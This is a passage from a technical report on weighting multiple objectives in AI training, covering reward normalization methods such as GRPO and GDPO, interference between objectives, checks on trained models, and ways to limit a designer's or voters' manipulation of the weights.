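*SURF* corrects the spacing during training. It starts from evenly spaced weights and trains a model at each one for a while. It then adds up the straight-line distances between neighbouring outcomes to estimate how far along the front each weight's outcome lies. Using these estimates, it picks new weights that should divide the front into equal lengths, and continues training from the existing models. On the quarter circle, one full correction moves the weight 0.25 to about 0.29 and 0.75 to about 0.71, and the gaps become 3.8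 and 4.0. In the experiments, each round moved the weights only 30% of the way to their new values, because half-trained models give unreliable distances.

The table shows the longest gap between neighbouring outcomes divided by the shortest, so a value of 1 would mean the outcomes are evenly spaced. The first three tasks are standard benchmarks. In the fourth, a small language model summarised Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for faithfulness to the post.

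| Task | Even weights | Optimistic linear support | *SURF* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure (smoothed) | 17.16 | 26.85 | 1.45 |
| Fishing and collecting wood | 1.75 | 2.49 | 1.12 |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 74.96 | 9.47 | 3.75 |
| Reddit summaries | 5.89 | not tested | 2.93 |

Optimistic linear support does badly on the first two tasks because it searches for corners without accounting for spacing. On the fishing task, all the methods had nearly the same hypervolume, so even spacing gave people a better set of policies to choose from, but the policies themselves were no better. The Reddit result of 2.93 is uncertain. Its standard deviation is 5.35 across ten batches of test posts, and all the batches tested the same trained models, so they don't show how much a second training run would differ.

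The guarantee for *SURF* covers two objectives and assumes that every change in w changes the outcome, which is false on a front with corners. A penalty for straying from a reference policy rounds off the corners. In the four-policy example, suppose the penalty makes the system choose each policy with probability proportional to e raised to its weighted sum. At w = 5/13, the expected scores are 4.44 for helpfulness and 6.90 for safety. The designer can move this outcome smoothly by changing w, which is impossible without the penalty. But a mixture of only B and D would be equally helpful and score 7.2 for safety, so the designer gives up about 0.3 points of safety for this smooth control.

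### One model for all the weights

Training a separate model for every setting of the weights takes a lot of compute. A weight-conditioned model takes the weights as an extra input and is trained on many settings of them, so one network can later produce a different policy for each setting.

Linear weights suit such a network poorly because its output would have to jump from D to B at 5/13, where every outcome on the edge between them is equally correct. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use the smooth Chebyshev rule instead. They prove that each set of positive weights then has exactly one best outcome, that this outcome is Pareto-optimal, and that every Pareto-optimal outcome is the best one for some set of positive weights. They also prove that the best outcome changes continuously with the weights, and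 at a limited rate as long as no weight comes too close to zero.

The proofs cover problems small enough to write out as a table of states and actions. Kubo and colleagues have no such guarantee for neural networks, which also have to estimate the ideal point. On eight benchmark tasks, their network had the best average rank by hypervolume among recent methods. This is encouraging, but hypervolume measures only how good the collection of outcomes is, not whether each outcome matches the requested weights. A model that produced A when the user asked for safety and D when the user asked for helpfulness would get the same hypervolume as one that did the opposite. The designer should therefore request a range of weights and look at the outcome for each, which requires no retraining.

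### How language-model training rescales the rewards

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that Girgis and colleagues adapted for constraints. Within each group of answers to the same prompt, GRPO subtracts the group's average from each answer's total reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

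The NVIDIA paper *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) shows that this loses information when there are several rewards. Suppose the model writes a group of two answers, scored on two yes-or-no rewards, and the first answer earns nothing. If the second earns one reward, the totals are (0, 1), and if it earns both, they are (0, 2). Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into (−0.71, 0.71), so an answer that satisfies both objectives gets no more encouragement than an answer that satisfies one.

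Their alternative, GDPO, standardises each reward separately within the group, multiplies by the weights, adds the results and standardises once more over the whole batch. Before that last step, the first group still gives (−0.71, 0.71), but the second gives (−1.41, 1.41). They compared GDPO with GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools. GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy with 80.7% of outputs in the right format, and GRPO reached 30.2% and 76.3%. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also separates the two groups, but the model they trained that way produced no outputs in the right format.

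These methods also treat the weights differently. GRPO divides the whole total by one number, which preserves the ratio of the weights, as *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out. A reward that varies more than the others still dominates, as expected from the effect of units. In a simulation in *MO-GRPO* (2025), a high-variance reward determined almost all of the advantage, and a low-variance one had a negligible effect. A reward on a large scale also inflates GRPO's divisor, which *CorrGRPO* corrects without changing the weighted total.

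*MO-GRPO* proves that standardising each reward separately makes the units irrelevant. But the trade-off rate between rewards then changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct and 15 are short enough. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.24, so at equal weights a point for length counts about twice as much as a point for correctness. If half the answers were too long instead, the two would count equally. GDPO therefore doesn't maximise exactly the weighted sum the designer wrote down, even if it trains better models.

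### When the length weight hardly matters

Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of changing a weight. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and set the weight on length to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. They then repeated the experiment with a conditioned reward, which gives credit for a short answer only if the answer is also correct.

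The table shows results on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Each cell lists accuracy, then the share of answers over the length limit. Before this training, the model had 55.4% accuracy, and 85.6% of its answers were over the limit.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
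| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

With the ordinary reward, cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the number of overlong answers, and only 0.25 clearly increased it. Liu and colleagues argue that writing less is much easier than getting more answers right, so the model learns to write less first, whatever the weights.

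This insensitivity could occur even if training worked, because a weighted sum can select the same outcome over a range of weights, as when 0.4 and 0.7 both select B. The first two columns of results are better evidence that training failed. At all four weights, GDPO's model was more accurate than GRPO's and broke the length limit less often. On this test, then, outcomes that the same model could reach dominated GRPO's outcomes, and no positive weights select a dominated outcome.

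The conditioned reward changes the objective by rewarding shortness only when the answer is correct. With the ordinary reward at equal weights, a short wrong answer earns 1, the same as a long correct one. With the conditioned reward, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one earns 1 and a short correct one earns 2. This protects correctness, and GDPO's average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 68.8% to 70.4% at a length weight of 1. But the reward no longer favors short wrong answers over long ones, which may account for much of the increase in overlong answers.

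Liu and colleagues conclude that the weights act more predictably with the conditioned reward. This is clearest for GRPO, where each cut in the length weight produced more overlong answers and higher accuracy. With GDPO, the results also moved in the expected direction, but nearly all the change came between length weights of 1 and 0.75. A designer who wanted 20% of answers over the limit would have had to search between those weights.

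### Interference between objectives

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained three small language models on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They tried their own method of combining the rewards and nine existing ones, including fixed weights and the smooth Chebyshev rule. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell well below its peak while another improved.

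By this definition, 19 of the 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Interference depended more on the model than on the method. Eighteen of the 19 runs used one of the two Qwen2.5 models, while eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives on Qwen3-1.7B under the same procedure. Larger models from the two families followed the same pattern. Weights that work on one model may therefore fail on another, though results from a small model may be a fair guide to those from a larger one in the same family.

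To check whether unstable training alone explained the fall in accuracy, they also trained a Qwen2.5 model only on accuracy. Its accuracy ended at 0.535, compared with 0.359 when it trained on all three objectives with fixed weights. Accuracy fell 0.059 from its peak in the accuracy-only run and 0.141 in the run with all three objectives, so most of the larger fall came from combining the objectives.

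They explain this by proving that a small training step improves an objective if its covariance with the total score is positive, and worsens it if the covariance is negative. The covariance is positive when answers with a high total also tend to do well on that objective. Suppose a system follows each of the four policies a quarter of the time. At w = 0.5, the covariance is 0.75 for helpfulness and zero for safety, so the next step makes the system more helpful and leaves safety about the same. At w = 0.6, the covariance is 3.4 for helpfulness and −2.5 for safety, so safety falls.

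The law describes a single step and doesn't explain every decline. In the mathematics runs, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though the covariance was negative for fewer than 1% of prompts.

An objective can also fall because the weights reward giving up some of it for gains in another. B wins at both w = 0.5 and w = 0.6, although its safety score of 5 is slightly below the system's starting score of 5.25. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its covariance drops below a target. At the highest target, final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. Leaving clarity aside, the original result scores higher under equal weights. COVER had by then raised the weight on accuracy to 74% of the total, so its result suits a designer who cares more about accuracy than the original weights implied.

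Their summarisation experiment is a more extreme case. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the source text fell from 0.241 to 0.054, while faithfulness rose. A four-token summary contains very little that could be false. COVER did not prevent or reverse this collapse.

### Weights that change during training

COVER is one of several recent methods that adjust the weights during training, usually to move effort away from objectives the model has already learned. Only some of these methods preserve the designer's priorities.

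*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one method for designers who have stated their priorities and another for designers who haven't. The first keeps the designer's weights and multiplies the total reward by a number between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest version of the model extends the known front. Every answer gets the same multiplier, so the trade-off rates don't change. But standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels a common multiplier, so the improvements that Lu and colleagues report for some GRPO settings probably have another cause, such as ordinary variation between runs.

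Their second method starts from equal weights and shifts them towards objectives whose improvement also helps the others or on which the model can still improve a lot. In one experiment, the weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. With GRPO, the method's best models averaged 650 tokens per answer and 83.6% accuracy, compared with 861 tokens and 83.0% for fixed equal weights. The answers were shorter even though conciseness had less weight, which is another reason not to predict an outcome from its weight. The method helped little on two other models, where shorter answers always meant lower accuracy.

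This second method doesn't suit a designer who wants equal weights. In the four-policy example, a drift from w = 0.5 to w = 0.75 would replace B with A, which has no safety. *APEX* (2026), a method for training image generators, also calculates its weights entirely from the state of training, so the designer's priorities don't affect them.

Two other methods multiply each of the designer's weights by a further factor. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026), the factor depends on how far the model has already mastered that objective, and setting every factor to one gives GDPO. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) make each factor proportional to the reward's standard deviation divided by its mean. They argue that when a reward is nearly perfect, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which GDPO magnifies by standardising the reward. In their example, standardising turns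 deviations of 0.05 in such a reward into 1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 from a reward that still separates good answers from bad ones.

Training responds to the product of the designer's weights and the factors He et al. add, although they present the two as independent controls. Suppose a designer gives correctness twice the weight of format, 90% of answers are currently correct, and 50% have the right format. The factors are then 0.25 for correctness and 0.75 for format, so format ends up with 1.5 times the weight of correctness. If the objectives were safety, at 99%, and helpfulness, at 50%, safety's factor would be only 0.09. That might speed up learning, but a designer who cares about the 1% of answers that are still unsafe would want a larger factor for safety. The measured benefit was also small. With GDPO, accuracy at using tools rose from 33.8% to 34.0% on a small model and from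 35.6% to 36.6% on a larger one.

If a designer uses such a method, it seems sensible to record the effective weights throughout and to finish training with the original ones. The changing weights then affect how training proceeds, but the last phase still optimizes for the outcome the designer chose.

### Checking a trained system

The first check is to report the average score on each objective before weighting, since a rising total can hide a collapse like that of the summaries. Averages can hide problems too, so the report should also include the worst cases. In one of the GRPO runs by Liu and colleagues, the average length reward stayed almost perfect after step 400, while the longest answers grew sharply and correctness declined.

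The designer can then score every trained model with every set of weights. The model trained with a given set should have the highest weighted sum under those weights. If another model beats it by more than chance would explain, training missed the outcome that the weights select. This check needs no extra training, but it only works if some run has found the better outcome. Suppose runs at w = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 end at D, C and A. At w = 0.5, C scores 5.5 and the other two score 5.0, so the check finds no problem. If the designer then trains at w = 0.6 and finds B, which scores 6.5 at w = 0.5, it becomes clear that the run at w = 0.5 missed a better outcome.

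Raising the weight on one objective, with the other weights unchanged, should never lower that objective's score. Suppose the model trained with the higher weight scored lower on the objective. Its total under the old weights can't be higher than the old model's, because the old model was the best for those weights. The extra weight adds less to its total than to the old model's, so the old model would have the higher total under the new weights, and the new model can't be the best for them. This holds for fronts of any shape, so if the score clearly falls, either training did not find the best policy or the method did not maximise the weighted sum.

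*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) contains figures that allow this test. Its method, ParetoPO, trains models to answer questions accurately with few calls to tools such as a search engine. The table shows accuracy, then the average number of tool calls, on a mathematics test and a set of general questions.

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on few tool calls | Mathematics | General questions |
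|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 71.5%, 0.6 | 41.3%, 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 78.2%, 0.8 | 47.5%, 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 79.2%, 0.9 | 47.6%, 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 80.0%, 0.9 | 48.0%, 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 78.7%, 1.1 | 47.6%, 1.0 |

When the weight on accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.8, accuracy falls on both tests and the model uses more tools, so the run at 0.6 dominates the run at 0.8. This may be due to chance, since the mathematics test has 500 questions and a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. ParetoPO also departs from a pure weighted sum in its second stage, which ranks answers by dominance and uses the weights only to order answers of equal rank.

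Li and colleagues take the similar results for weights from 0.4 to 0.8 as a sign of robustness. This helps a designer who is unsure of the weights, but it also means that the weights give little control in this range. Keeping the weights fixed at 0.6 and 0.4, instead of adjusting their effect during training, lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points on mathematics and 0.7 on general questions.

The designer should repeat the run with different random seeds and at slightly higher and lower weights to separate real effects from chance. In Lu and Jiang's study, final accuracy with fixed weights had a standard deviation of 0.05 over three seeds. With that much variation and three runs at each of two weights, a difference in mean accuracy below about 0.08 could easily be due to chance. If the runs at one weight split into two very different groups, such as some at B and some at D, the weight is probably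 close to a threshold.

Training on each objective alone shows how much it could gain without competition from the others. *APEX* reports such runs for an image generator. Training only on legible text raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92, and training only on a human-preference score raised that score from 21.72 to 23.53. Training on four objectives with equal fixed weights achieved 88% and 50% of those gains, reaching 0.88 and 22.62. This comparison would show a designer that equal weights hadn't given the two objectives equal shares of their possible gains, although a fair compromise doesn't have to do that. Each figure comes from one run.

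The table lists how the main faults show up and what to try next.

| What the designer sees | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The total rises while one objective collapses | The weights favour the trade, perhaps because of the units | Write out the trade-off rate and ask whether anyone accepts it |
| Another trained model has a higher sum at the same weights | Training missed the selected outcome | Train for longer, or start from the better model |
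| Raising a weight lowers its objective, even with new seeds | Training failed, or the method changes the weights | Record the effective weights and retrain with fixed ones |
| Runs at one weight end at very different outcomes with similar sums | The weight is near a threshold | Choose between the outcomes directly |
| The outcome stays the same over a wide range of weights and then jumps | The front has a corner or a dent | Use a floor or the Chebyshev rule to look for outcomes in between |
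| An objective does far better alone than at any reasonable weights | The objectives conflict, or the model is too small | Try a larger model before changing the weights |

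## Limiting the designer's discretion over the weights

A designer who has compared several trained systems knows roughly which weights lead to which outcome, and can choose the outcome first and then the weights that produce it. This matters when the designer's interests differ from those of the people affected. A company might profit most from outcome A while its users would be better off with outcome B. The reachable set is the set of outcomes that score highest under at least one of the weight vectors the designer may use, so it shows how much power the designer has.

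### Limits on weights, scales and options

In the four-policy example, a designer who may use any w can reach A, B or D, and so can make the safety score 0, 5 or 10. If a regulator requires w to be between 0.4 and 0.6, only B is reachable, and it no longer matters who sets the weight. The same limits leave the designer more choice on a smooth front such as the quarter circle, where they allow any safety score from 5.5 to 8.3.

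The limits only work if the designer can't change anything else. Suppose the designer may double the safety scale, so that B scores (8, 10) and D scores (0, 20). B's weighted sum is then 10 − 2w and D's is 20 − 20w, so D wins for any w below 0.556. A designer who wants D can set w = 0.5, which looks neutral. If the designer halves the safety scale instead, A wins for any w above 0.556. Adding a second safety grader that always agrees with the first and has the same weight is equivalent to doubling the scale.

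Control over the list of options gives the designer even more power. If the designer never trains B, or leaves it out of the comparison, D wins for w below 0.444, C wins between 0.444 and 0.545, and A wins above 0.545. The designer can then get C, which no weights select when B is available.

| What the designer may do | Reachable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Choose any w | A, B, D |
| Choose w from 0.4 to 0.6 | B |
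| Choose w from 0.4 to 0.6 and double the safety scale | B, D |
| Choose w from 0.4 to 0.6 and double or halve the safety scale | A, B, D |
| Choose w from 0.4 to 0.6 and leave B off the list | A, B, C, D |

A regulator can prevent the company from manipulating the scales by limiting trade-off rates in fixed units. With the units suggested earlier, a w between 0.4 and 0.6 means that preventing one harmful answer is worth between 667 and 1,500 helped users. A limit stated in those terms stays the same even if the company changes the safety scale. The list of options is harder to control because nobody knows every policy the company could have trained, but the regulator could at least require the company to report every system it did train and evaluate.

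### Harsanyi's theorem

If some principle determined the right weights, the designer would have no discretion over them. The best-known attempt to derive a weighted sum from principles is John Harsanyi's 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose a group and all its members maximise expected utility, and the group respects unanimity, meaning that it likes one option at least as much as another whenever every member does. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

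In outline, the proof represents each lottery by the list of expected utilities it gives the members. If two lotteries have the same list, every member is indifferent between them, so the group must be indifferent too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list. Because the group maximises expected utility, its utility for a mixture of two lotteries is the average of its utilities for the two, weighted by their probabilities. A function with this property is a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant. Unanimity ensures that none of the weights has to be negative.

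Suppose the users of a system care only about its helpfulness and the public cares only about its safety. They disagree about every pair of the four policies, so unanimity doesn't rank any of them. The theorem allows A, B or D, depending on the weights, but rules out C for the same reason that no weights select it. The group must prefer a lottery between B and D to C, so it must also prefer B or D itself to C. Someone who still wants C has to reject one of the assumptions, for instance by arguing that the choice is made only once and averages don't matter.

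The assumptions don't have to hold exactly. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if the group's utility never goes against a unanimous preference by more than ε, it stays within ε/2 of a weighted sum. A committee that goes against unanimous preferences only slightly is therefore still close to using weights.

Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorems are hardly relevant to social ethics, as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) recount in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. A common version of this objection is that the utilities in the theorem describe people's choices between lotteries. Those choices partly reflect attitudes to risk, so the utilities may not measure how well off people are. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) finds that one of the axioms is much stronger than it looks, because it requires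 two very different notions of utility to coincide.

### What the theorem leaves open

Even if we accept every axiom, the weights could be anything. In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) show that the outcome can depend on how each group's utilities are scaled. Suppose two equally large groups choose between options *a* and *b*, and *b* has a utility of 0 for everyone. In the first group, *a* has a utility of 1 for 90% of people and −1 for the rest. In the second, it has a utility of 1 for 30% and −1 for 70%. The groups' average utilities for *a* sum to 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so *a* wins. If we triple the second group's utilities, the sum becomes 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and *b* wins. Nobody's choices have changed, so we can't tell from data on choices which scale is right. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey conclude that the scale is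 entirely at the planner's discretion.

Equal weights therefore need two further principles, a common scale and equal treatment. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* points out that the original theorem lets some people count more than others, and that an assumption of equality is easy to add. Harsanyi also argued separately that an observer with an equal chance of turning out to be any member of society would maximise average utility. This argument helps somewhat in weighing users against bystanders, but not in weighing helpfulness against safety, because those are objectives rather than people the observer could turn out to be.

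*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) calls a theory incomplete if it leaves the user to choose weights in every instance, because it may then give no guidance at all. It adds axioms that require decisions in different cases to be coherent, and these force all the weights to be equal. Peitler and Schlag also start from Harsanyi's theorem and reach equal weights on a 0–1 scale by adding anonymity, which requires that swapping two people's preferences not change the result. Objectives, unlike people, have no claim to equal treatment, as noted earlier, but the demand for coherence applies well to them too. A company that uses w = 0.75 to judge its own product and w = 0.3 for a competitor's should have to explain the difference.

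### Committing before the options are known

Making designers set the weights before they know the options can stop them from choosing weights to get the outcome they want. A designer who has seen the four policies and wants A can set w = 0.72, which looks like a moderate preference for helpfulness. Without that knowledge, the designer would have to set w close to 1 to be confident of getting the most helpful policy, which would make the bias obvious.

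Committing to a weight also prevents an honest designer from correcting a poor choice. A designer who commits to w = 0.38 gets D, which helps nobody, even though a slightly higher weight would have given B. A company that has trained similar systems before may already know the shape of the front quite well, so the commitment restrains it less than it seems to.

One compromise is to let designers see the overall results before they choose the weights, but not adjust the weights later for individual cases. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for distributing donor livers in the United States. They recorded deaths, differences in access between regions, and transport distances, and left the choice among the undominated rules to the policy community. The chosen rule then ranks the candidates for each liver automatically,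 so policymakers can't adjust the weights to favour a particular patient. A company could similarly choose weights on one set of test cases and apply them unchanged to new ones.

### Combining several people's weights

Another way to limit the designer's discretion is to share it among several people. Suppose a regulator would set w = 0.2, an engineer 0.3 and a sales manager 0.8. The regulator and the engineer want D, and the sales manager wants A.

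The average of their weights is 0.43, which selects B. Averaging respects unanimous preferences, because if every person's weighted sum is higher for one outcome than for another, so is the average of those sums. But a person can gain by exaggerating. If the engineer claims to want 0.1, the average falls to 0.37 and selects D, which the engineer values at 7.0, compared with 5.9 for B.

The median is 0.3, which selects D. With two objectives, nobody can gain by lying about their weight when the group uses the median. A false report either leaves the median unchanged or moves it further from the liar's true weight, and moving w away from someone's true weight never gives them a better outcome. The drawback is that the sales manager has no influence, since the result would be the same if they wanted 0.4 or 1.

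With three or more objectives, the medians may not add up to 1. Suppose Kim, Lee and Sam assign these weights to helpfulness, safety and speed:

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Lee | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Sam | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Median, rescaled | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Median with artificial votes | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

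Rescaling the medians makes lying worthwhile again. If Lee reports (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), the rescaled result is (0.53, 0.35, 0.12), and its total difference from Lee's true weights falls from 0.13 to 0.09.

Economists who study how groups divide a budget have found a way round this, shown in the last row. For three people, the method adds four artificial votes to each objective, at 0, t, 2t and 3t, and raises t until the medians add up to 1, which here happens at t = 0.233. Nobody can then bring the result closer to their own weights by lying, if distance is measured as the sum of the absolute differences. But this guarantee is about weights, and people usually care about outcomes, so someone might accept weights further from their own if those weights selected a better policy.

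### Fitting one reward to everyone's comparisons

Developers of language models usually collect comparisons from many people and fit a single reward to all of them, rather than asking people for weights. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the standard fitting method, based on the Bradley–Terry model, can violate unanimity when the reward is a weighted sum of features. It can rank response A below response B even though every person ranks A higher.

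The proof uses three responses a, b and c, each with a near-copy. A majority ranks a first and c last, and a minority has roughly the opposite ranking. Everyone prefers c's copy to c. The copy is slightly worse on one feature and slightly better on another. To separate a, b and c as the majority does, the fitted reward puts so much weight on the feature where the copy is worse that c gets a higher reward than its copy.

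The fitted reward can also rank responses differently from the majority even when the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking that some weighted sum could express. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that respects both unanimity and the majority in such cases. They also show that any rule that uses only the majority's preference in each pair of responses sometimes violates unanimity. Averaging people's weights never violates unanimity, but a developer who has only comparisons doesn't know each person's weights.

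### Voting on policies and serving groups separately

People can also vote on the policies themselves. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, recommend this because the result doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's reward. Under the Borda count, a policy gets one point from each voter for every policy that voter ranks below it. Together, the regulator, the engineer and the sales manager give D 6 points, B 5, C 4 and A 3, so D wins.

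The proportional veto core protects minorities better. Roughly, any x% of the voters can veto x% of the options. The sales manager is a third of the group and prefers the other three policies to D, so can veto D. The regulator and the engineer together can veto A. This leaves B and C, and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

Real systems have far too many policies to rank one by one. Alamdari and colleagues therefore use the polytope described earlier, in which each point gives the share of time a policy spends on each action in each state. They define a policy's rank for a person as the fraction of the polytope's volume taken up by policies that person likes less. This lets them efficiently compute a policy in an approximate veto core. A Borda count winner always exists but is computationally hard to find, so they use integer programming. In their experiments, the most appealing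 rule was quantile fairness, which is based on how high the chosen policy stands in each person's ranking.

Voting ignores how strongly people feel, though, and it still depends on how someone describes the options. Listing the same action twice under different names changes the volumes, which may change the winner.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey suggest averaging people's choices instead of their utilities. In the example with two groups, 90% of one and 30% of the other choose a, so with equal weights the planner would choose a with probability 0.6. They prove that the planner agrees with everything the groups agree on about choice probabilities if and only if it takes such an average. The planner still has to set each group's weight, but the meaning of those weights doesn't depend on a utility scale.

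This can miss good compromises. With equal weights, the regulator, the engineer and the sales manager would get D with probability 2/3 and A with probability 1/3, for an average score of (3.3, 6.7). A lottery between B and D could give the same helpfulness with a safety score of 7.9, and all three would prefer it.

If the system can treat people differently, the groups may not need to agree on the weights. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, sort people into clusters with similar preferences and learn one set of weights and one policy for each cluster. They measure how well the weights represent each person by the share of comparisons on which that person agrees with their cluster. For the three people in the example, average agreement over the six pairs of policies rises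 from 61% with a single weight of 0.43 to 94% with a weight of 0.3 for the regulator and the engineer and 0.8 for the sales manager.

Their method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much they care about it. It also requires choosing the number of clusters, and more clusters represent people better but are harder to tell apart. Separate policies work well for matters of taste, such as answer length, but poorly when one group's policy harms others. For example, the sales manager's cluster would get A, which has no safety, and bystanders would bear some of the harm.

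### Designers who pick weights to get a ranking

*Strategic weight manipulation in multiple attribute decision making*, by Dong, Liu and colleagues, defines an option's ranking range as its best and worst positions over all possible weights. The range shows how far a designer can move an option by choosing the weights. In this report's four-policy example, A and D can each come anywhere from first to last, B anywhere from first to third, and C only second or third. One of the paper's examples has three options and four attributes, and each option comes first under some weights. This is easy to arrange, because an option that is best on one attribute comes first when that attribute gets all the weight.

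They also calculate the smallest change in the weights that produces a desired ranking. Starting from w = 0.5, a designer who wants D has to lower w by just over 0.115, while one who wants A has to raise it by just over 0.214. *Multiple Attribute Strategic Weight Manipulation With Minimum Cost* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) extends the problem to groups whose members give ranges of weights and want compensation for changing them. *Almost optimal manipulation of a pair of alternatives* (2023) applies a similar idea to pairwise comparisons. It finds the set of answers closest to the original set that makes two chosen options tie, and uses the distance between the two sets to measure how hard the manipulation is.

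In simulations, Dong and colleagues found that ordered weighted averaging is harder to manipulate than a weighted sum. Ordered weighted averaging assigns weights to an option's highest score, second-highest score and so on, whichever objectives they come from. Options A and D then always tie, because each has one score of 10 and one of 0, so the designer can't favour either. But the method also prevents an honest designer from giving safety more weight than helpfulness.

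Composite indices, which combine many statistics into one score, raise the same concern in public debate. The OECD's *Better Life Index* compares well-being across its member countries on 11 criteria, which start with equal weights that users can change. Kasparian and Rolland (2012), in *OECD's 'Better Life Index'*, found that 16 countries could come first under suitable weights, but only Canada, Australia and Sweden did so over a substantial share of all possible weights. The order of most pairs of countries hardly depended on the weights. So a government that wants its country to rank first may be able to find weights that achieve this, but it will have trouble defending them if they are far from what anyone else would choose.

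### Respondents who misreport

If the designer has to take the weights from a survey, both the respondents and the organiser have an incentive to manipulate the result. *Manipulation of individual judgments in the quantitative pairwise comparisons method* (Strada and Kułakowski, 2022) distinguishes manipulation by the organiser from manipulation through the respondents. The organiser can add or remove experts, criteria or comparisons, or change the order of the questions. An outsider can also bribe an expert to answer dishonestly.

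They assume that a bribe costs one unit per altered comparison, and look for the fewest alterations that put one option above another without making the answers too inconsistent. Their algorithms sometimes fail, so the consistency check gives some protection, but it isn't reliable. In the earlier example of the analytic hierarchy process, changing the rating of safety over speed from 5 to 4 changed the selected policy from D to B, and both sets of answers passed the check.

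Adding experts can be just as effective. In an example from *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* (Kułakowski, Szybowski and colleagues, 2023), six experts all rank the same option first, and it leads the runner-up by 0.37 to 0.31 in their combined scores. A dishonest organiser then adds two experts who strongly favour the runner-up, which now wins by 0.33 to 0.27. Kułakowski and colleagues propose giving less influence to experts whose answers are outliers or unusually inconsistent. They also cite a result by Sasaki that there are very few situations in which answering honestly is the best strategy whatever others do.

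Their proposal would help against the two added experts, but it treats honest dissent as a sign of manipulation. In a group of engineers, the only person who speaks for patients may well be an outlier. A rule that removes outliers is safer for questions of fact, such as a machine's reliability, than for questions about what matters.

Payments can give groups a reason to report their values honestly. Suppose a developer trains a model for users, who value each point of helpfulness at $1 million, and a charity, which values each point of safety at the same amount. The developer chooses the policy with the highest total reported value. If both groups report honestly, that is B, at $13 million. Without payments, the charity can gain $5 million by doubling its reported values, because the developer then chooses D.

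To prevent this, the developer can charge each group for the loss it causes the other. Without the charity, the developer would have chosen A. Choosing B instead costs the users $2 million, so if the charity reports honestly, it pays $2 million for a policy worth $5 million to it. If it exaggerates and gets D, it pays $10 million for a policy worth $10 million to it and gains nothing. Each group does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other reports.

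In practice, the rule favours groups with more money, because they can pay more for the outcome they want. The developer also needs to know which policy it would have trained without each group, which may take an extra training run per group. If those runs don't find the best policies, the payments are wrong and the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

### Publishing and checking the weights

Outsiders can judge weights only if the designer publishes them with their units, the exact definitions of the objectives and the list of options. It also helps to publish the share of admissible weights under which the chosen option still wins. For example, if all admissible values of w are equally likely, B wins for 33% of them when w can range from 0 to 1, but for 72% when it can range only from 0.3 to 0.6.

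A designer can easily manipulate the share, though, by rescaling an objective. Doubling the safety scale lowers B's share of all weights from 33% to 28% and raises D's from 38% to 56%. The trade-off rates at which the choice would change are better to report because they don't depend on the scale. Here they are 400 and 1,600 helped users per prevented harmful answer.

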